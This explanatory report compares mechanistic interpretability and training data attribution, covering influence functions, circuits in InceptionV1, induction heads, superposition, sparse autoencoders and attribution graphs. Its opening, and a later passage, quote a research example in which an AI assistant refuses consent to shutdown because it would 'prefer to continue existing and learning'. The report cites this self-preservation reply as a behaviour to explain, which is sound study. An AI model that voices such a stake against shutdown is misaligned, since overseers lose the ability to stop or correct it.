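# Circuits and training data: how mechanistic interpretability and training data attribution relate

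## What are the two ways of explaining a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability and training data attribution are two ways of explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer the trained network into parts and algorithms that people can understand. In training data attribution, they estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

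*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant does not consent, and answers that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". One way to explain this answer is to find which internal parts of the model produced it and what they computed from the question. Another is to find which training text led the model to answer this way. Candidates include novels about computers, stories of people in mortal danger, and ordinary sentences that happen to contain the words "continue existing". Finding one of these explanations would not provide the other.

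### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output. It is made of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give a total of 1.5, which is positive, so the activation is also 1.5.

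After training, a neural network's weights stay the same for every input, but the network computes new activations each time. Training data can therefore affect a later answer only through the weights, and the weights affect the answer only through the activations they produce. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the weights produce the answer through these activations, and training data attribution studies how the data affects the weights and, through them, the answer.

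The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. It needs a measure of error, the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

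θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss, and η for a small number that sets the step size. Each step usually averages the loss over a batch of examples, and training repeats the step many times. The finished weights don't record which example changed which weight in which direction, so researchers have to reconstruct or estimate that information.

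Most large language models today are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that many later researchers adopted. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total kept at each position in the text. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

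Two kinds of layer alternate in the model. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each copying information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and contains neurons of the kind described above, typically four for each dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues show why the heads matter by describing a model with no layers. It can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". To answer a question about being shut down, a model has to combine information from words at many positions, and in a transformer only the attention heads do that.

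Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on less material, such as sample dialogues or human judgements about which of two answers is better, so that it behaves as an assistant. A refusal to be shut down could come from either stage. The assistant in the shutdown exchange was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed influences for pretrained models only, so they could find a novel that contributed to the answer but not a fine-tuning dialogue that did.

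### Changing the model and changing the data

Both approaches make causal claims. The natural way to test such a claim is to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes, but the two approaches change different things.

In mechanistic interpretability, the researcher changes a component of the trained model. For example, to test whether one attention head carries the information that a question concerns a shutdown, the researcher runs the model on the prompt and records the probability of a refusal, then ablates the head by setting its output to zero and runs the model again. A variant replaces the output with the same head's output on a different prompt. If the refusal becomes much less likely, the head mattered on this prompt. The test leaves all weights outside the ablated part unchanged and takes little more computation than running the model twice.

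For training data attribution the corresponding test is counterfactual retraining: change the training set, train again, and compare the two models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, state this exactly. Let the training examples be z₁ to zₙ, and let θ̂ be the weights that give the lowest average loss over all of them. Now leave out one example z, and let θ̂₋z be the weights that give the lowest loss over the rest. The effect of z on the model's handling of some test case is then

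L(z_test, θ̂₋z) − L(z_test, θ̂)

A positive difference means the model does worse on the test case without z, so z helped, while a negative one means z hurt. Koh and Liang also consider keeping z in the training set but changing it slightly.

Retraining can change every weight in the network, whereas an ablation alters one part, so their results need to be interpreted differently. If the training set contains forty near-copies of a passage, removing one copy and retraining may change almost nothing, because the network can learn the same thing from the other thirty-nine. A small effect from one deletion therefore does not mean that the passage's content was unimportant.

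The larger difference is how much computation the interventions take. Koh and Liang ran some experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images that is tiny by current standards, and used 55,000 training examples. Testing each of those by deletion would take 55,000 training runs. For a large language model, even one extra pretraining run is a major expense, so most work in training data attribution estimates the result of retraining without doing it. The main tool is the influence function, a formula that approximates how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. Interpretability researchers can often carry out the intervention they care about, whereas attribution researchers mostly have to predict the result of theirs. Much of the dispute about attribution results concerns how good those predictions are.

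### Two histories

Chris Olah's line of work starts, for this report, with *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on networks that classify images. The technique starts with an image of random noise and, keeping the network's weights fixed, uses derivatives to adjust the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The resulting image is a clue to what the neuron detects. Training also uses derivatives, but to adjust the weights while the examples stay fixed.

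After Olah moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shifted the focus from single neurons to the weights between them, proposing that these form circuits, small sub-networks whose algorithms a person can read. Olah then left to help start the AI company Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues extended this work from image models to transformers. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared a neural network to a mysterious program found on the internet that can do things no one knows how to program, and said everyone would rush to reverse-engineer it.

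The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Olah too. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the series of articles that began with *Zoom In*, and quotes Olah on why he chose it. In the late 2010s, interpretability in image recognition mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Many researchers had come to distrust them. A senior colleague at Google Brain told Olah that "all interpretability is bullshit", and Olah wanted a term that would get such sceptics to take a second look. He used "mechanistic" to exclude saliency maps and to signal that the goal was now to work out how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. Nothing in his account suggests that he also meant to exclude training data attribution.

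This boundary soon became less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic interpretability" has at least four meanings, ranging from a strict one (finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output) to a very loose one that covers all interpretability research. The strict sense excludes training data attribution, which explains how the network came to be as it is, not the steps from input to output. Usage has since broadened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, devotes a chapter to training data attribution.

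People disagree about how much of this was new. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding what happens inside neural networks, but admits that personal experience colours this view. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016, and that the newcomers often rediscovered those researchers' results. Barez and colleagues trace the history back further, to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks represent concepts. Olah's line of work is the best-known part of this longer history, and it made circuits the central object of study.

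Training data attribution has older, separate roots in robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when a few data points are bad. For example, the measurements 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a mean and median of 10. If someone mistypes one of the 10s as 1,000, the mean jumps to 208 but the median stays at 10. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated this sensitivity as a derivative, the rate at which an estimate changes as a little more weight goes to data at a given value. A point's influence on the mean grows without limit as the point moves away from the rest, while its influence on the median stays bounded.

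Hampel wanted to know which estimators were safe to use. Other statisticians wanted to know which data points a particular fitted model depended on, so they deleted or reweighted cases and looked at how the fit changed. Cook (1986) noted that attempts to give these diagnostics a firm foundation had relied on Hampel's influence curve, but thought the curve might be more of a hindrance than a help because it depends on the true distribution behind the data.

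Koh and Liang, at Stanford, brought the idea to deep learning. They wrote that existing methods explained how a fixed model arrives at a prediction, for instance by altering the input and watching the output, and they asked where the model came from. Their examples of existing methods include early saliency work, so both lines of research were partly a response to the same kind of explanation. Olah looked further into the model, while Koh and Liang went back to its data. Neither line grew out of the other. Koh and Liang's paper appeared in March 2017, eight months before *Feature Visualization*, and they trace their method to statistics.

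Both approaches inherited the word "attribution" from their shared background, but they use it differently. In *Feature Visualization*, it means working out which part of an input made the network respond, which is what a saliency map shows. In "training data attribution", it refers to examples the network saw during training, which may look nothing like the input.

The two lines of research came together at Anthropic in 2023. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) had already used influence functions to trace a language model's predictions back to training examples, as an alternative to heatmaps over the words of the input, but model size remained an obstacle. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions before 2023 were image models with 300 million parameters (numbers set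 during training, nearly all of which are weights). Grosse and colleagues applied them to a language model with 52 billion parameters.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" presents its method as a complement to circuits. Reverse-engineering works from the bottom up, and the paper says it would be "a tall order" to connect it to the striking behaviours of large models. Olah had conceded much the same in the 2021 interview. He said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Influence functions work from the top down, starting with a behaviour, such as a model's refusal to be shut down, and they can be used without first understanding the mechanism behind it.

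The project brought together people from the two fields more than it combined their methods. The three lead researchers came from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre. Nelson Elhage, first author of the transformer circuits paper, built core infrastructure for the project, and three more of its seventeen authors had also worked on that earlier paper. Olah was not one of the seventeen. The two papers covered different parts of the transformer. Elhage and colleagues had mostly studied small models with attention heads and no MLP layers, while Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the weights in MLP layers. Grosse and colleagues warned that influence functions describe small changes around the trained weights, and expected them to miss some of what happens during training, including the formation of complex circuits.

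## How did Olah and colleagues read circuits from neurons?

To read a circuit, a researcher first needs to know what its neurons respond to. Olah's group worked this out mainly on InceptionV1, a Google image classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons. It was trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. The group used feature visualization and also searched existing images for those that activated a chosen neuron most.

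### Finding out what a neuron responds to

In feature visualization, the researcher runs the network on an image of random noise and computes, for every pixel, how fast the chosen neuron's activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. Each pixel then moves a little way in the direction that raises the activation:

x_new = x + η ∇ₓ a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation on it, and η is again the step size. The formula matches the training step, except that it has a plus sign and updates the image instead of the weights. The researcher repeats this update many times.

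In this plain form, the method fails, producing mostly noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in real photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes several remedies, all of which restrict the image. One penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up. A stronger remedy uses a second model, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can't be sure whether a detail came from the neuron or the second model.

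Searching a dataset avoids these problems because the images are real and varied, and it can show what activates the neuron weakly as well as strongly. But things in photographs occur together, so it can be unclear which of them the neuron detects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah discussed a neuron whose top images showed dogs' heads. The neuron might have detected only snouts, or a kind of fur found on heads. The optimised image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head. This is evidence that the neuron detects heads, because optimisation adds things to the image only because they raise the activation.

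Researchers can also use dataset images to correct a misreading of an optimised image. For another neuron, the optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The researchers then optimised several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, and some of the results had no eyes. The neuron responded mostly to fur, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

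### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues built on these methods to make three claims about neural networks in general. They called the claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of a neural network and that people can understand them. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, though a single neuron is often enough. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which the group considered a major obstacle. They also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand too. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features.

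The last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Much of the research's value depends on it. If it holds, researchers can build a catalogue of features that applies to many networks, but if it mostly fails, they have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive if this claim proved false, but not if the other two did.

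### Reading a car detector

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, one for each position relative to the later neuron. When the earlier neuron is active at a given position, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

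One neuron in the middle layers responds to cars. Its inputs from the layer below include neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies. Olah and colleagues could read the grids of weights as a rough description of a car, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, only because they knew what these inputs respond to.

In a simplified example with invented weights, each grid has only two positions. Windows have a weight of +2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels have the reverse. If an upright car activates the window neuron at 3 and the wheel neuron at 2, the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. If the same car is upside down, the total is 3 × (−1) + 2 × (−1) = −5, which the network replaces with zero. The real neuron has finer grids and many more inputs.

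Researchers can check a reading like this by editing the network. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to both. This surprised the group, because a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easier to learn. If the reading is correct, removing a right-facing detector should mainly make the network worse at recognizing animals that face right. Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify such animals.

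By 2020 the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Olah added that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Do curve detectors detect curves?

Many researchers doubted that neurons had such clear meanings. Some thought that image networks respond mostly to texture, and that a supposed ear or face detector was really detecting a texture that happened to occur with ears or faces. Curve detectors made a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and the disputed detectors of whole objects. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of curve detectors. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

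Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what the neurons respond to. Images optimised to activate the neurons reliably contain curves. The ImageNet images with the highest activations contain curves at the expected orientation, and those with moderate activations contain flawed or slightly rotated curves. When the researchers drew artificial curves, the neurons responded near the expected orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family started.

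The other three arguments use the weights. Each curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. The weights connecting it to a simpler detector of the same orientation form a grid, and the large positive weights in that grid lie along a curve, so the curve detector adds up small pieces of curve along a longer one. Pieces with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The neurons in the next layers that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.

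The last kind of argument seems to us the hardest to dismiss, though perhaps not in every detail. The group wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, following the algorithm they thought they had found. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these hand-built neurons with the learned ones on artificial curves and found that they approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. A merely plausible explanation of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

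The group did not know what many of the smaller weights did, and could not rule out that the neurons also responded to some rare second stimulus. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand for a single curve neuron, without seeing its activations. Strong activations matched curves well but were rare, and clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average output. The group attributed the rest to noisy images and to subtle curves that the sorting had missed. They had expected to understand the curve family in a week, but spent months on it.

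### Induction heads

The best-known finding of Elhage and colleagues, from the weights of their small attention-only transformers, was the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern.

An attention head determines which earlier tokens to take information from and, separately, what information to copy. To determine which tokens to use, the head computes a vector called a query from the current token's residual stream, and a vector called a key from the residual stream at each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that token.

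*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with the opening of *Harry Potter*. The models split "The Dursleys" into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When the phrase has appeared once and the model has just read "The", "D" and "urs" again, the circuit predicts the next token, "leys", in two steps, with one head for each.

The head in the earlier layer, a previous-token head, copies information about the preceding token into the residual stream at every position. At the first "leys", the stream therefore includes the fact that the preceding token was "urs". The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current token, the second "urs", and its keys from what the previous-token head added. The best match is the first "leys", because "urs" came before it. The induction head attends there and copies "leys", making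 it more likely as the next token.

A single head could not do this, because it computes its attention from the two positions it compares, and without an earlier head the stream at "leys" contains nothing about the token before it. Induction heads therefore need at least two layers. The circuit works for almost any pair of tokens, so it does not depend on having seen "Dursleys" in training. It can also cause errors. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" in the passage precede "Dursley", so when "Mrs Potter" first appears, a model with induction heads predicts "D" and does worse than it did before it had them.

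### What happens when induction heads form

Reading weights this way was too difficult in larger models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They computed a head's prefix-matching score by generating 25 random tokens, repeating the sequence four times, and measuring how much of the head's attention went from each token to the tokens that had followed its earlier copies. Because the tokens were random, a model could predict them only from the repetition, not from familiar phrases. To count as an induction head, a head also had to raise the probability of the token it attended to.

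The researchers then followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They compared the heads' scores with in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts text when it has more preceding text. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

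Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same short period, which was also visible as a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no such bump.

This timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause in-context learning. For the larger models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots from all of training, so two changes could easily appear to coincide. A more serious possibility is that the models learned a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point, and that induction heads were one of several results.

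To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of the previous token into the key of the current one. This change made the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. The experiment is good evidence that this mechanism is enough to produce the jump, though larger models may also use others.

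More ambitiously, Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence included hand-picked heads that copied random sequences but also did more abstract things. One, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, attended to the matching words when the same text appeared in English, French and German. They considered their causal evidence strong for small attention-only models, but rated their evidence for the claim about large models as medium and correlational.

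### Testing a circuit by ablation and patching

To get causal evidence, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one head at a time and measuring in-context learning again. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in the large models because it would have taken too much compute.

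An ablation's result depends on what the researcher holds fixed. For the published results, the researchers first ran the model and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, forcing all the others to attend as before. This isolates what the head contributes directly to later outputs. But a previous-token head matters to the induction circuit because it affects where the induction head attends, which this test holds fixed. The test could therefore make a necessary part of the circuit look unimportant.

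The results also depend on how in-context learning is measured. Removing most of the other heads appeared to *increase* it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from repetition earlier in the text. When the general knowledge is damaged, repetition may make more difference to the predictions, so the score rises even though the model has become worse.

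Setting an output to zero has a further drawback, which is that later layers may never have received such an input in training. The variant that inserts the head's output from another prompt, called activation patching, avoids this. Take the prompts "Mrs Potter waved. Mrs" and "Mrs Smith waved. Mrs". The researcher runs the model on the Potter prompt and saves one head's output at the last token, then runs it on the Smith prompt with that output in place of the head's own. Let d be the model's score for "Potter" minus its score for "Smith", before it converts scores into probabilities. The effect of the patch is

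(d_patched − d_Smith) / (d_Potter − d_Smith)

If d is 4 on the Potter prompt, −4 on the Smith prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Replacing the head's output has moved d three quarters of the way from its Smith value to its Potter value. An effect near 1 would mean the head's output was enough to switch the answer by itself.

A large effect shows that the head carries information about which name to repeat, at least on these prompts. It doesn't show that the head helps predict a surname after "Mrs", because both prompts have that in common and the patch doesn't change it. A small effect is harder to interpret, because another head may carry the same information and compensate for the change.

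Neither test shows *how* a component does its job. Olsson and colleagues published a replication alongside their paper that came closer to testing this, by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Scherlis replaced heads' actual attention in a two-layer model with the idealised pattern that the explanation predicts, and measured how much of the loss difference caused by ablation this recovered. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the attention's contribution unexplained.

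### What this work said about training data

The photographs that activate a neuron most show what it responds to after training. They don't show which images caused it to form, even when they come from the training set. For example, a clock face may strongly activate a curve detector that would have formed just as well without any clocks in the training set.

Olah and colleagues connected one of their findings to the training data. They found it unsurprising that InceptionV1 had many neurons for dogs, because ImageNet requires a network to distinguish about a hundred breeds. This is a sensible inference from the list of categories, but they did not support it with a retraining experiment.

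They called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They found curve detectors in four image architectures, and some simple features also formed in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet. This suggests that no particular ImageNet photograph is essential for those features. But the task and data seem to matter in other cases. Olah noted that some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features, and listed as an open question when and why such features form.

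Olsson and colleagues trained a second set of small models on books alone, and the same jump occurred. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, argued that what a model needs to form induction heads depends on how useful induction is for predicting its dataset. The experiment showed that training on books was enough for induction heads to form, but it did not identify which passages produced them. Every model trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, and the researchers did not remove particular passages to see whether the heads still formed.

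## Is the neuron the right unit of explanation?

Olah and colleagues could read the car detector in InceptionV1 because each of its inputs seemed to have a single meaning. Another neuron in the same network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, called polysemantic, make a circuit much harder to read. If this one had a large positive weight to the car detector, a cat's face would count as evidence for a car, just as a car's front would. The weight alone wouldn't show which of the two the network relies on, or whether some other weight cancels the effect of the cat's face. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

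Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That year, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this result and distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse: polysemanticity, which researchers observe, and superposition, which is one explanation for it.

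### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction of its own, and the directions overlap. Take a layer with only two neurons and three features to store:

cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. When the input contains only a cat, the two activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure how much of a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for the cat and −0.5 for both the car and the boat, although the input contains neither. This false signal is called interference. It does no harm here because the later layer can replace negative totals with zero.

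If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The reading for the cat is 0.5, the reading for the car is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the reading for the boat is −1, which becomes zero. The network recovers the right two features but at half their strength. If all three appear, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture.

The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each of the three independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, but if each appears in half of inputs, two or more coincide half the time. Most of what a language model must represent is rare in this sense, and a real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for far more directions with much less interference. But neither neuron in the example stands for a single feature, because the first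 changes with all three and the second changes with cars and boats.

Early evidence for superposition came from toy networks that Anthropic researchers trained on artificial features in 2022. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test on a layer of 8,192 neurons, only a few of which are active at a time, in a model trained on natural language. A dense layer of 1,024 neurons learned to reproduce that layer's output with a normalised squared error of 0.078. A narrow layer can thus approximate the output of one eight times as wide, as the hypothesis requires. The test doesn't show whether ordinary training leads to the same arrangement, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

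### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the directions before they can read any circuits. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder multiplies it by the weights W_e, adds the constants b_e and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The result, f, has one entry per feature and usually many more entries than x. The decoder rebuilds the activations from f, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every active feature, and λ sets its size. Researchers typically keep each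 column of W_d at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging the columns.

The penalty can also make the autoencoder learn the wrong features. In the example above, a dictionary with the three original directions represents the picture of a cat and a car as two features of strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an extra entry for "cat with car", pointing along (0.5, 0.87), needs only one feature, with a penalty of λ. If such pictures are common enough, the penalty favors learning the combination even when the network treats cats and cars separately. Barez and colleagues discuss failure modes including features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that change with the random starting point.

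The method's first results were still striking. In October 2023, Anthropic reported that an autoencoder had extracted more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a very small language model, including coherent ones for uppercase text and DNA sequences. In 2024, the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. So at least some features affected the model's behavior and didn't just label its inputs.

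*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated how much of a language model's performance the features preserve when a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability did not realise this, perhaps partly because almost all papers on sparse autoencoders reported the loss on a linear scale. Rises from 1.5 to 2.0 and from 4.5 to 5.0 look the same on that scale, but the first is much worse because the last improvements in loss take the most training.

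Directions themselves are also open to doubt. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Neither result should be possible if a vector's direction always represents one concept and its length represents how much of that concept is present. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they may not be typical of the directions a model uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" direction that would exclude them.

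### Attribution graphs

Describing a circuit requires knowing how features interact, as well as what they are. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. These graphs rely on transcoders, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups with sparse autoencoders as "interpretable replacement networks". A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so a transcoder's features represent steps in the computation. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer.

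The researchers replace the MLP neurons with these features to make a replacement model, then run it on a prompt with the attention patterns copied from the original model. With attention and a few scaling factors fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant, so an activation of 2 and a constant of 0.8 contribute 1.6. The graph consists of the active features and the largest of these contributions.

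One published graph concerned the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as activation patching, applied to a group of features the researchers had identified from the graph.

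These graphs leave out a good deal. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of cases. To get a graph for one prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an "error" node. The graph then gives the original answer exactly, but some of that answer comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed. On the *Harry Potter* passage, a graph could show that information about "leys" passed from its first appearance to the current token, but not why the head attended there. Choosing where to attend is the main thing an induction head does. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

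Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### The return to neurons

Neurons have one advantage over learned features because they are the units in which an MLP layer computes. The layer applies its nonlinear step, such as replacing negative totals with zero, to each neuron separately. For this reason, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes neurons as privileged by construction, but it warns that a privileged unit can still have several meanings.

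In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread its evidence. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, so he was partly criticizing his own work. He now argues that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread across dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

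The essay also reports an experiment on InceptionV1. The original researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several for specific cars. If networks combined unrelated things in one neuron when they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have had the most mixed neurons instead.

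This comparison is the best part of the case because the two explanations predict different results. It is less relevant to language models, which may have to represent far more than a classifier with a fixed list of categories. For language models, Cammarata relies on a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

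In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He cautions that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job, and he presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

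Goodfire followed this with measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, or "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every run raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

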